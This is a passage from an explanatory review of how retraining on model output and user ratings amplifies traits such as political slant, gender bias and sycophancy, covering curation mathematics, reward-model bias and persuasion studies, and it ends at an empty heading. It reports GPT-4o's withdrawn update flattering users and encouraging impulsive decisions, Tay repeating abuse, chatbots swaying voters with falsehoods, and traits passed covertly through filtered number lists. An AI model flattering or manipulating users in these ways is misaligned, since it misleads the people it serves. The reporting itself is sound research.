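The researchers repeated the fine-tuning runs in which a trait had grown. When they kept the first model and changed only the random numbers used afterwards, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts. When they retrained the first model as well, it grew in one of 170. Larger sets of synthetic examples, from 250 to 1,000 a round, kept the blissful tone stable without strengthening it. With enough starting examples, the tone persisted for 20 rounds.

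When a trait grew stronger, the text also tended to deteriorate. The model that scored highest for superstitious optimism ended up writing little except lucky emojis. This limits the danger to some extent, because a developer would notice such a model and people would be unlikely to republish its answers.

The third kind was direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. The preferred answer always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original. The training minimises

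−log σ(β [log π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺) − log π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻)]),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability from the model that began the round, *y*⁺ is the preferred answer, *y*⁻ is the rejected one, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The setting β controls how firmly the training holds the model near its starting point. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than they were at the start of the round.

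In continual training, each round starts from the model the previous round produced. Under this setup, superstitious optimism and bliss grew across a wide range of settings, reaching the maximum in some runs. The answers often remained coherent, though their sentences became shorter. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly increased. Most of the growth disappeared when each round restarted from the original model.

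Restarting from the original model before each round of preference training can keep a political slant from compounding. Suppose each round doubles the odds of a left-leaning answer. A model that starts at 55% and continues from round to round reaches 71%, 83% and then 91%, while a model reset to 55% before each round reaches 71% every time.

The researchers also trained a model continually on its own documents, without preferences, and found no amplification. Amplification required a preference that pointed the same way in every round. They created one artificially by always preferring the newest model, so the experiment does not show whether real users' choices would also point consistently in one direction.

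### Gender bias in biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tracked gender bias over five rounds of training. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies divided equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote synthetic biographies, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one or by writing a new one after seeing three examples.

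The researchers tested the model by having it read real biographies and choose between each person's profession and a similar one, such as physician for a nurse. For each profession, they subtracted the model's success rate on women's biographies from its rate on men's. The table shows the root mean square of these 28 differences in percentage points, a measure that gives large gaps extra weight.

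| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual, real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continual, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Restarting, real openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarting, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

When the researchers kept training on the human biographies instead, the gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2, so synthetic text seems to have widened it. For nurses, men's biographies went from 9 points behind women's to 43 points behind in the first continual run, which strengthened a stereotype the model already had.

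But the pattern is less regular than the name "fairness collapse" suggests. One of the four runs ended almost where it began. With restarts and real openings, the gap jumped in the first round, then fluctuated but didn't grow further. Results for some professions also swung sharply. Between the fourth and fifth rounds of the first run, the difference for fashion models went from 21 points in women's favour to 24 points in men's, which looks like noise.

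Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. After one round of the first run, the gender gap had already widened, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had barely changed, from 42.1% to 42.0%. By the fifth round the score had fallen to 32.1%, but training repeatedly on human biographies also lowered it, to 34.6%, so much of the loss came from the narrow subject matter. In the continual run with three examples, the score fell to 24.6%, about what guessing would achieve on four-option questions. The gender gap shrank in that run, but the model also got worse at recognising professions in general, so the smaller gap doesn't show an improvement.

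### Traits that pass through unrelated text

All the experiments so far are based on the assumption that a model picks up a trait from text that displays it. Cloud, Le and colleagues found an exception in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the lists so that only numbers remained, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the filtered lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

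The effect appeared when the two models started from the same or very similar parameters, and generally did not when they came from different base models. The second model also had to train on the numbers; reading them in a prompt was not enough. A mathematical result partly explains these conditions. If both models start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on any of the first model's output cannot move the second model further from the first. The adjustment that makes the second model imitate the numbers also carries over some of the first model's other traits.

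Removing every political document from a model's output might therefore not remove its political slant. The risk is greatest when a company trains a new version from the same base model that produced the text, and much smaller when a competitor with an unrelated model collects the text from the web. The paper studied harmful behaviour and preferences for animals and trees, not party politics. The mechanism also passes on a trait without making it stronger. The Chicago experiments with restarts met the shared-parameters condition, but their traits mostly faded or held steady.

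### Why the results conflict

Part of the answer is where the trait came from. The Chicago researchers implanted traits that their original models mostly showed only weakly. A restart kept only what the synthetic text carried, so imperfect copying tended to weaken the trait. GPT-2, however, leaned right before the experiment, and Qwen2.5-0.5B already had a gender gap of 10.3 points. Restarting from either model brings back its original bias, and the synthetic text adds to it. This cannot be the whole explanation, since returning to GPT-2's original behaviour would give only 46.8% right-leaning articles, not 67.6%.

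The preference experiments are easier to reconcile, because amplification depends on whether the preference favours the trait and whether each round builds on the last. Slant did not grow when Wang, Cai and colleagues rewarded quality, but traits grew when the Chicago researchers rewarded resemblance to the latest model.

The studies also differ in what they count as amplification, which accounts for some of their disagreement. GPT-2's right-leaning share rose 13.9 points from generation 0 to its peak, which would fall short of the Chicago threshold of 15. Llama 3.1's rose 15.5 points in continual training, but the experiment ended after three rounds and the threshold applies only from the fourth. The comparison is rough because one scale measures the share of articles and the other measures intensity.

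Repeated passes over the same text may also contribute. Both political experiments used five passes over each text per round, and Sumit and colleagues found that even a second pass narrows a model's output. This would help explain why slant grew in Llama 3.1 despite exact sampling. But in the GPT-2 run with 25 passes, slant grew less at first, so more passes do not always make it grow faster.

Other differences remain unexplained. More synthetic data made traits stable in the Chicago experiments, yet slant grew in Llama 3.1 when it was trained on 5,000 examples per round. Accumulating old data lowered the right-leaning share in GPT-2 but only slowed its rise in the newer models.

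It is also unclear why both political experiments drifted to the right. They used the same news collection and the same type of classifier, so they are not independent evidence about direction. The next experiment should swap the two sides, starting with a left-leaning majority and having the right-leaning group leave. If the output then moved left, the loop would be strengthening whichever side had the advantage. If it moved right again, the cause would more likely be the news collection, the classifier or a lean in the original models.

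## How users' choices and ratings push a model one way

The Chicago experiments with continual preference training left open whether real users' choices would point the same way in every round.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when models train on generated outputs that users have selected. They started from Midjourney, a program that generates four pictures for each request and lets the user enlarge one. JourneyDB, a public training set, collects the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from the pictures users chose and not from the ones they passed over. Chatbot users filter text in the same way when they get two drafts and post the one they prefer.

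### What one round of choices does

Suppose a model shows a user *K* answers, and each answer *x* has a reward *r*(*x*), a number for how much users like it. The user picks *x* with probability

exp(*r*(*x*)) / (the sum of exp(*r*) over all *K* answers shown),

where exp(*r*) is the number 2.718… raised to the power *r*. Of two answers with equal rewards, each has a 50% chance. If one reward is 0.2 higher, that answer's chance is 55%. Developers use the same rule, known for two answers as the Bradley–Terry model, to train reward models on preference data.

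The next model trains on the picks alone. If it learns them perfectly, the probability of each answer changes from *p*(*x*) to

*p*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × *H*(*x*).

*H*(*x*) is *K* times the chance that users pick answer *x* when it appears beside *K* − 1 other answers drawn at random from the same model. An answer exactly as popular as the others has an *H* of 1 and keeps its share of the model's output. *H* cannot exceed *K*, so when users choose between two answers, one round can at most double an answer's share.

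Now suppose that every answer leans either left or right, that a share *p* of them leans left, and that users see two at a time. Both lean left with probability *p*², and then the pick leans left whatever the user does. They differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If users take the left-leaning answer in 55% of those cases, the new share is

*p*′ = *p*² + 0.55 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p* + 0.1*p*(1 − *p*).

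The initial data in the table are 55% left-leaning. In the last two columns, the developer mixes in reference data each round, and these are always 55% left-leaning.

| Left-leaning share | Picks only | 10% reference data | 50% reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Round 1 | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.2% |
| Round 2 | 59.9% | 59.2% | 56.8% |
| Round 3 | 62.3% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| Round 10 | 77.2% | 68.5% | 57.4% |
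| In the long run | 100% | 72.8% | 57.4% |

When trained on users' picks alone, the model ends up giving only left-leaning answers, even though users just slightly prefer them. A stronger preference would lead to the same result faster. If left-leaning answers start at 55% of the total, their share takes 20 rounds to pass 90% when users pick left 55% of the time, and about 100 rounds when they pick left 51% of the time. Each round is a whole model generation, so the second case would take decades at one or two generations a year.

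Users' preferences determine which way the model shifts, regardless of the slant in the initial data. A low temperature instead strengthens whichever side already has the majority. If 30% of a model's answers were left-leaning, the same users would raise that share to 32.1% in the first round. Over later rounds, the model would lose its right-leaning slant and then develop a left-leaning one.

The 55% preference is an invented figure, and the speed of the process depends on it. Companies could estimate the true figure from their own records of which answer users clicked when one leaned left and the other right.

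### Why divided opinion moves fastest

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward rises in every round, and by how much at least:

new average of exp(*r*) ≥ old average of exp(*r*) + ((*K* − 1)/*K*) × (variance of exp(*r*)) / (highest exp(*r*)).

The variance measures how much the answers differ in popularity. If they are all equally popular, users' choices leave the model unchanged. In the two-answer example, the variance is greatest when the model is evenly split, and a round then moves the share by 2.5 points. When 90% of answers are left-leaning, a round moves the share by only 0.9 points, because most users see two left-leaning answers and their choice between them makes no political difference. The variance eventually falls to zero as the answers become uniform. Users' preferences therefore shift a model more on a contested question where it gives mixed answers than on one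 where it nearly always gives the same answer.

Selection is stricter when users choose from more answers. With the same reward gap of 0.2, one round raises the share from 55% to 57.5% with two answers and 58.7% with four, and the result approaches 59.9% as the number of answers grows. After ten rounds, the share reaches 77% with two answers and approaches 90% with very many.

That limit also shows the link with preference training. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the weight of the penalty, the solution is

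*p*(*x*) proportional to *p*₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β),

where *p*₀ is the starting model. Retraining on picks from very many answers multiplies each probability by exp(*r*(*x*)) in every round, up to a common factor, so *t* rounds multiply it by exp(*t* × *r*(*x*)). The result is the same as one run of RLHF with β = 1/*t*. A company that collects the answers people chose to repost, and does nothing else, is in effect training its models on users' preferences, with a penalty that gets weaker every year.

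The reference data have the same role as the penalty. Ferbach and colleagues proved a limit on how far the model can move from the reference data, but it holds only when these data make up more than 1 − 1/*K* of each round, where *K* is the number of answers users choose from. That is more than half for two answers and more than three quarters for four. The simple example needs less, since the table shows that even 10% reference data stopped the share at 72.8%.

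### When the preference is for something else

Users' choices can change a model's politics even if the users don't care about politics. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on 50,000 small photos in ten classes, such as planes. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 new pictures, and a program standing in for users kept 2,500. The program favoured pictures that an image classifier labelled with confidence, whatever the label. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the classes' shares, equal at first, became increasingly unequal. When two thirds of each round's data came from a fixed reference set, the shares stayed roughly equal and the classifier's confidence still rose. All their experiments used pictures or artificial data points, so the case for a similar effect on political text rests on the mathematics.

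Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for this side effect in preference training. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, but the formula covers any trait that an answer either has or lacks. If a share *p* of the starting model's answers has the trait, training changes the share by

*p*(1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *m*.

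Training gives each answer a weight that grows with its reward. The average weight is *m*₁ for answers with the trait, *m*₀ for answers without it, and *m* for all answers. The trait spreads if *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀, whatever the reason for the difference.

Suppose that 55% of answers lean left, that 60% of the left-leaning answers and 50% of the right-leaning ones are thorough, and that raters reward thoroughness and ignore politics. If training gives thorough answers twice the weight of cursory ones, the average weight is 1.6 for left-leaning answers (*m*₁) and 1.5 for right-leaning ones (*m*₀), and the left-leaning share rises to 56.6%. With ten times the weight, it rises to 58.7%. It can never pass 59.5%, the left-leaning share of the thorough answers, because by then every answer is thorough and raters have no difference left to reward. If users preferred left-leaning answers for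 their politics, the share could keep rising to 100%.

Stronger preference training can reverse the direction in which a trait is moving. Shapira and colleagues point out that the weights grow so steeply with the reward that a few rare answers with very high rewards can dominate the average, and a trait that was fading can begin to spread. A developer who tests a model after light training therefore cannot assume that heavier training will continue the trend.

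### Users who disagree

The analysis so far assumes that all raters have the same preferences. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, add a random personal deviation to how much each rater likes each answer. Without reference data, the loop still converges, but on the answers with the highest average appeal, and answers that only a minority likes disappear.

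They also proved that the outcome is then unstable, as the two-answer example shows. If users pick the left-leaning answer 51% of the time, the model ends up giving only left-leaning answers, and if they pick it 49% of the time, only right-leaning ones. A change in who uses the product, or in how the company words the rating button, could therefore reverse the long-run result. When half of each round's data comes from the 55% reference data, the model's share of left-leaning answers settles at 55.5% in the first case and 54.5% in the second.

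Zhao and colleagues draw the deviations independently for each answer, which suits passing moods better than party loyalty, since a partisan leans the same way on every answer shown. Suppose instead that 55% of users always pick a left-leaning answer when they see one and the other 45% always pick a right-leaning one. With two answers, the formula is the same as before and the left-leaning share still climbs to 100%, because a right-leaning user who sees two left-leaning answers has to pick one of them, and that click counts for the left. With three answers this happens less often, and the share settles at 65%. With four it settles at about 59%, and with very many at 55%, the users' own mix. Extra answers thus speed up the loop when users share a mild preference but restrain it when users belong to firm camps, so the usual side-by-side comparison of two answers is the worst case for camps.

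*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a model's owner first chooses which outputs it should learn from, and the public then chooses which ones to share. If the owner and the public like exactly the same answers best, all other answers disappear, and faster than they would with one selector. If their favourites only partly overlap, only the answers that both like best remain. Suppose a company likes neutral and cautious left-leaning answers equally, while its users like cautious and fiery left-leaning answers equally. The model would end up with only the cautious left-leaning answers, even though neither side set out to remove neutral ones.

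Falahati and colleagues conclude that if the company and its users have no favourite answers in common, the company decides which answers survive and users only choose among them. This seems too strong as a general rule. In the two-answer example, suppose the company's selection favours right-leaning answers 52% of the time and users then favour left-leaning ones 55% of the time. If all the training text passes through both selections, the share of left-leaning answers grows in every round, because the users' preference is stronger. The company's preference prevails if it selects more strictly than its users do, or if what users share makes up only a small part of the training data.

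Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the owner and the public have different favourites, no loop of this kind can keep some of what only one side likes best, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from any starting point all at once. A developer who wants to preserve minority views therefore has to accept unequal influence, accept a result that permanently depends on the first model's slant, or add something from outside the loop, such as reference data.

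All these models keep users' tastes fixed, but *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets tastes drift towards whatever the generative model produces.

### Hostile raters and rival models

Some raters may try to make a model worse. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to pick bad answers on a competitor's service, so that the competitor's next model pleases its real users less. They prove that the model still improves for real users if the attackers' preferences correlate positively with those of real users. If the correlation is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed, though the model does not necessarily get worse.

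In the two-answer example, real users pick the left-leaning answer 55% of the time. If a fraction *f* of all raters are attackers who always pick the right-leaning answer, the overall rate for the left-leaning one is 0.55 × (1 − *f*). This drops below 50% once *f* exceeds 9.1%, or about one rater in eleven, and the loop reverses. The threshold is low because real users have only a weak preference. If they picked the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, attackers would need to be about 29% of raters.

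Wei and Zhang warn that adding real data is not a sufficient defence. In the example, real data greatly weaken an attack but do not cancel it. If attackers make up 20% of raters, the left-leaning share falls towards zero when the model trains on picks alone. When half of each round comes from the reference data, which are 55% left-leaning, the share settles at 52.0%. This is still to the right of the reference data, and it is not what real users prefer. Without the attack, their picks would have brought the share to 57.4%.

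Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, is the best-known early case of users deliberately pushing a chatbot one way. Users sent it racist and abusive messages, it began to post similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Some of those posts only repeated what users had told Tay to say, so Tay is more an example of manipulation by hostile users than of the slow loop described here.

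Models from different companies can also train on one another's output. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) trained two image generators on a mixture of real photos and selected pictures. A scoring program stood in for each generator's users, one preferring warm colours and the other cool colours. The researchers then gave the warm generator 2,000 more selected pictures per round, raising the selected share of its data from 50% to 60%. This moved it closer to its own users' taste when no more than 30% of its generated data came from the cool generator. In a set-up with a larger share from the cool generator, the extra pictures moved it further away, because many of them reflected the preference for cool colours.

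Suppose one company's users pick the left-leaning answer 55% of the time and another's pick the right-leaning answer 55% of the time. If both models start with the same mix of left- and right-leaning answers and each trains on equal amounts of both companies' picks, the two effects cancel and neither model's slant changes, even though each company sees its own users consistently favor one side. If both user groups leaned left, training on both companies' picks would not slow the models' drift to the left.

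In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained two small language models, one that summarised long articles and one that paraphrased short texts, only on each other's output. The models' scores on their own tasks hardly changed. What users reward in one kind of request may therefore have little effect on another. For example, clicks on recipes or computer code might not change a model's political answers.

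### What open reward models prefer

Companies rarely train a language model directly on raw clicks. They usually train a reward model on user feedback, then use its scores to train the language model. If the reward model scores one side's political statements higher, it applies that bias throughout training and consistently pushes the language model toward that side.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three reward models that anyone can download. GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of statements for the test. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was widest in the largest model, but the three also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not be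 the reason.

An obvious possible source of this slant is the opinions of the people who rated the answers. To exclude those opinions, the researchers trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones. They used four datasets: science questions, claims checked against Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They trained on each dataset with three sizes of the base model Pythia, and left-leaning statements again scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations.

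Fulay and colleagues examined two possible causes, political content in the datasets and writing style. Political content was rare, at about 2% in one dataset and under 1% in the others, and they had removed what they found before training. Style could matter if false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words such as "not", because a model could then confuse the two. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the facts written by language models, so style may explain that result, but it did not on the other three datasets, where the cause is still unknown.

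The lean also varied by topic. On taxation, both groups of reward models scored the right-leaning statements higher. The ordinary models leaned left most strongly on climate change and animal rights. Those trained on truth leaned left most strongly on labour unions, but leaned right on the death penalty. A single score for "political bias" would hide these reversals. GPT-3.5 wrote the statements for both sides, and it may have argued one side better on some topics.

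### Where the preference could come from

One explanation is that a reward model keeps the leanings of the language model it was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked value-laden questions, such as what the greatest thing ever is, and scored every possible one-word answer. Llama-based models gave higher scores than Gemma-based ones to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". Even when one developer had trained a model of each kind on the same preference data, the Llama version ranked "freedom" first and the Gemma version ranked "love" first. The researchers found the same difference in the base models before any preference training, and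 it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data.

These values do not map onto left and right, but the finding suggests a possible explanation for the result of the truth experiment. All 12 combinations started from Pythia, whose training set, The Pile, was the most left-leaning of the pre-training sets that Ceron and colleagues examined. Training on plain facts may mostly have turned Pythia's existing associations into scores. Repeating the experiment with a base model pre-trained on politically balanced text would test this.

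If the explanation is right, reward models can create a feedback loop, much as quality classifiers trained on a model's ratings can. A reward model built from a slanted base model can keep the slant, and its scores can then push the next chatbot the same way, even if no rater prefers either side.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) offers a different explanation. It argues that developers' aims of making models helpful, honest and harmless rest on norms that correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. If so, reward models trained to serve those aims should be expected to lean left. This does not easily explain why the reward models leaned right on taxation. The effect is also hard to distinguish from raters favouring their own side, because a rater can mark down an answer as harmful when the real objection is political.

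Finally, some of the gap may reflect differences in factual accuracy. A reward model that has learned what scientists say about the climate will give lower scores to statements that deny warming, which are more common on one political side. This could explain part of the lean on climate change, but little of the lean on labour unions, where the dispute is mostly about values.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the answers of 60 groups of Americans to 493 survey questions on subjects from science to personal relationships. The models most closely matched people from the South and people with less formal education. They also matched people with low incomes and people who support neither major party well, but matched people with more extreme ideologies poorly. The best-matching groups were largely the same across the seven models. Instructions to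 answer as a member of a particular group barely changed the scores.

Two of the seven, UltraRM and a model from the OpenAssistant project, also come from the families in which Fulay and colleagues found a left-leaning preference. The results can both be right because the studies measured different things. Fulay and colleagues tested which of two opposed statements scores higher. Elle turned the scores for all the answers to a question into percentages and compared these with the percentages of people who gave each answer. If a reward model scores all the answers about equally, its percentages will be nearly even and will most closely match those of groups whose members are divided. That may be why the models matched groups with extreme ideologies poorly, since members of those groups tend to agree with each other. Fulay and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to the feedback loop because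 preference training depends on which of two answers scores higher.

Both studies cover small open models, and most of Elle's data comes from the third quarter of 2024. The reward models behind commercial chatbots are private and may have a different political slant.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how users' ratings helped push a deployed model towards flattery, which the company did not want. The case did not involve a slant towards any party. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version praised users too readily, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night.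 On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that the ratings probably made the shift towards flattery larger because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

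This is the company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it did not publish a version of the model trained without the thumbs signal, so how much the ratings were to blame is unknown. The account still fits the covariance argument well, because agreeable answers were over-represented among those users liked, and giving likes more weight in training produced more agreement.

OpenAI's checks before the launch failed to catch the model's sycophancy. The company let a small number of users try the new version and compared their ratings, choices and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. It had used much the same measure to train the model and to approve it, so a political slant that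 users enjoyed would also pass such a trial.

A chatbot that flatters its users can also pick up their political slant directly. If 55% of the users who mention their politics lean left and the chatbot agrees with every one of them, 55% of its political answers to them lean left. Agreement alone copies the users' political mix into the transcripts without amplifying it. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that chatbots do shift their answers towards the asker's apparent politics. Ratings can amplify the imbalance if one side rates answers more often. If left-leaning users, 55% of the total, rate one answer in 50 and right-leaning users rate one in 100, the left supplies 71% of the ratings. A company that trains on those ratings is then using feedback from a group that leans much further left than its users as a whole.

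## How models change what people write and believe

Ratings and clicks can push a model toward one political side even if no user changes their mind. Models also influence their users, which creates a slower feedback loop. A chatbot with a political slant shifts what people write or believe, they publish the resulting text under their own names, and developers collect it as human writing. Fresh human writing limited the drift in the earlier calculations, but it does so less well if it already carries part of the model's slant.

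### Writing with a model's help

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without AI help. The others saw text suggested by GPT-3, which they could accept word by word or ignore. Hidden instructions made GPT-3 produce arguments for social media in one group and against it in the other.

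People who wrote alone argued in 28% of their sentences that social media is good and in 38% that it is bad. Those with the favourable model were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical model were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Few let the model write for them. On average, people with a model wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from its suggestions. In a survey later in the same session, 45% of the people who had used the favourable model said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect was about half a standard deviation on the posts and about a fifth on opinions.

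The larger effect, on what people wrote, matters more for the feedback loop because developers collect posts and can't observe opinions. However, 86% of the full sentences that the model suggested took the assigned side, making it far more one-sided than an ordinary chatbot. The study also used a topic on which few people have entrenched views, so the effect on posts about abortion would probably be smaller. Most participants did not notice the slant. Even among those who disagreed with the model, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced.

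These figures give a rough idea of how far writers follow a model. On a scale from −1 (every sentence critical) to 1 (every sentence favourable), posts written alone averaged about −0.1, the suggestions were near 0.86 or −0.86, and the model moved the posts by 0.29. That is about a third of the distance. In the first worked example, people and models added equal amounts of text, each model leaned ten points further left than its data, and the output levelled off at 75% left-leaning. If new human texts also move a fraction *s* of the way from 55% towards the model's output, the long-run level becomes

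55% + 20 points / (1 − *s*), up to a maximum of 100%.

If everyone wrote with such an assistant, *s* would be a third, and the output would settle at 85% and the human texts at 65%. If a quarter of writers used one, the figures would be about 77% and 57%. If the models added no slant of their own, the 20 points would be zero, so influence on writers only enlarges a slant that other steps have added.

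People also use models to edit text they have already written. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), heavy use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. Models also changed the meaning of essays when told only to correct grammar. By contrast, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that when models rewrote text, they made its style more uniform but preserved the core meaning. If the first paper is right, the immediate result of editing may be blander text, which would weaken a slant.

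### Publishing a view one does not quite hold

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, offer an economic explanation of why people publish text that does not fully match their views. In their model, each user has a preferred position on some scale, the AI has a default position, and it takes effort to explain what one wants. The AI returns a compromise:

output = *w* × the user's message + (1 − *w*) × the default,

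where *w* = σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_U²). Here σ_A is the spread of opinion the AI expects among users, and σ_U is the vagueness of the user's message.

Suppose a journalist's position is −2, well to the left of the average user at 0, and the AI's default is 0.5, slightly to the right. With σ_A = 1 and a vague message (σ_U = 1), *w* is 0.5 and the article's average position is −0.75. A more detailed message (σ_U = 0.5) raises *w* to 0.8 and moves the average to −1.5. A journalist in a hurry may accept the first version.

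Users whose views are close to the AI's default output accept it as it is. Those further away explain to the AI what they want, and those furthest away write without it. A slanted default therefore slants public text even though no one's opinions change. Castro and colleagues prove that the average text cannot lean further from users' average view than the default does, but it leans almost as far when explaining oneself and writing alone both take a lot of effort.

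They then train each new AI on the previous round's output, starting from an unbiased AI. If everyone has to use the AI and all opinions fall within some fixed limit, all output collapses to the default after a finite number of rounds. If people can write alone, some variety always survives, because the people the AI serves worst stop using it and their own writing enters the next round's data. In simulations of this case, the variety of output fell and recovered in cycles. The survival of variety depends on people still being able to write without help, and on developers collecting what they write.

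### Conversations that shift opinions

A chatbot can also change what people think. Fisher and colleagues had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a neutral, liberal or conservative chatbot, as Petrova (2025) reported in *Just a few chats with a biased AI*. In one task, they discussed obscure topics on which few people had firm opinions, such as a wildlife law from 1900. In the other, they divided a city budget between four departments and discussed it with the chatbot. In both tasks, slanted chatbots moved people from both parties towards their side. About half of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, but it influenced them just as much as those who did not.

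Two larger studies appeared in December 2025. In the *Nature* study, a chat of about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The *Science* study covered more than 700 political topics and nearly 77,000 British voters, The Spokesman-Review reported. Chatbots told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by about 8.3 points, and those told to present many facts moved them by almost 11, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Telling GPT-4o to present many facts also reduced the accuracy of its statements from roughly 80% to 60%.

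In most of these experiments, the researchers instructed the chatbot to take a side, whereas the feedback loop depends on what a chatbot does when nobody asks it to persuade. A Yale study came closer to ordinary use by testing history summaries that popular chatbots wrote in reply to simple questions. The summaries shifted readers' social and political opinions (Yale University, *AI's hidden bias*, 2026), even when the information was accurate (Dolan, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, 2026).

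In an experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 weakened political attitudes but did not strengthen them (*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*). This is evidence against the idea that conversations with chatbots mainly entrench existing views.

Changed attitudes may also be a poor guide to changed behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation with a chatbot about a petition made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Posting an opinion online is an action too, so opinion surveys alone cannot show how much a chatbot changes the text that later models learn from.

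### How long the effects last

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI models were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, including championship debaters and professional fundraisers. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect, whether or not the claims were accurate.

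In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policies.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

The median gap was ten months, and by then about six sevenths of the AI's effect had disappeared. Earlier studies of chatbot persuasion had followed people for only one or two months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a much smaller study of moral judgements with about 50 people, reports an effect that was still present after two weeks and had, if anything, grown, but the evidence for the effect at two weeks is weak (*p* = 0.043).

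If a company releases one or two model generations a year, most of a single conversation's effect on a person will have faded before the next model is trained, but anything that person posted in the meantime will still be online. Daily chatbot use might also renew the effect before it fades, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated conversations to future research.

### A bias passed from people to a model and back

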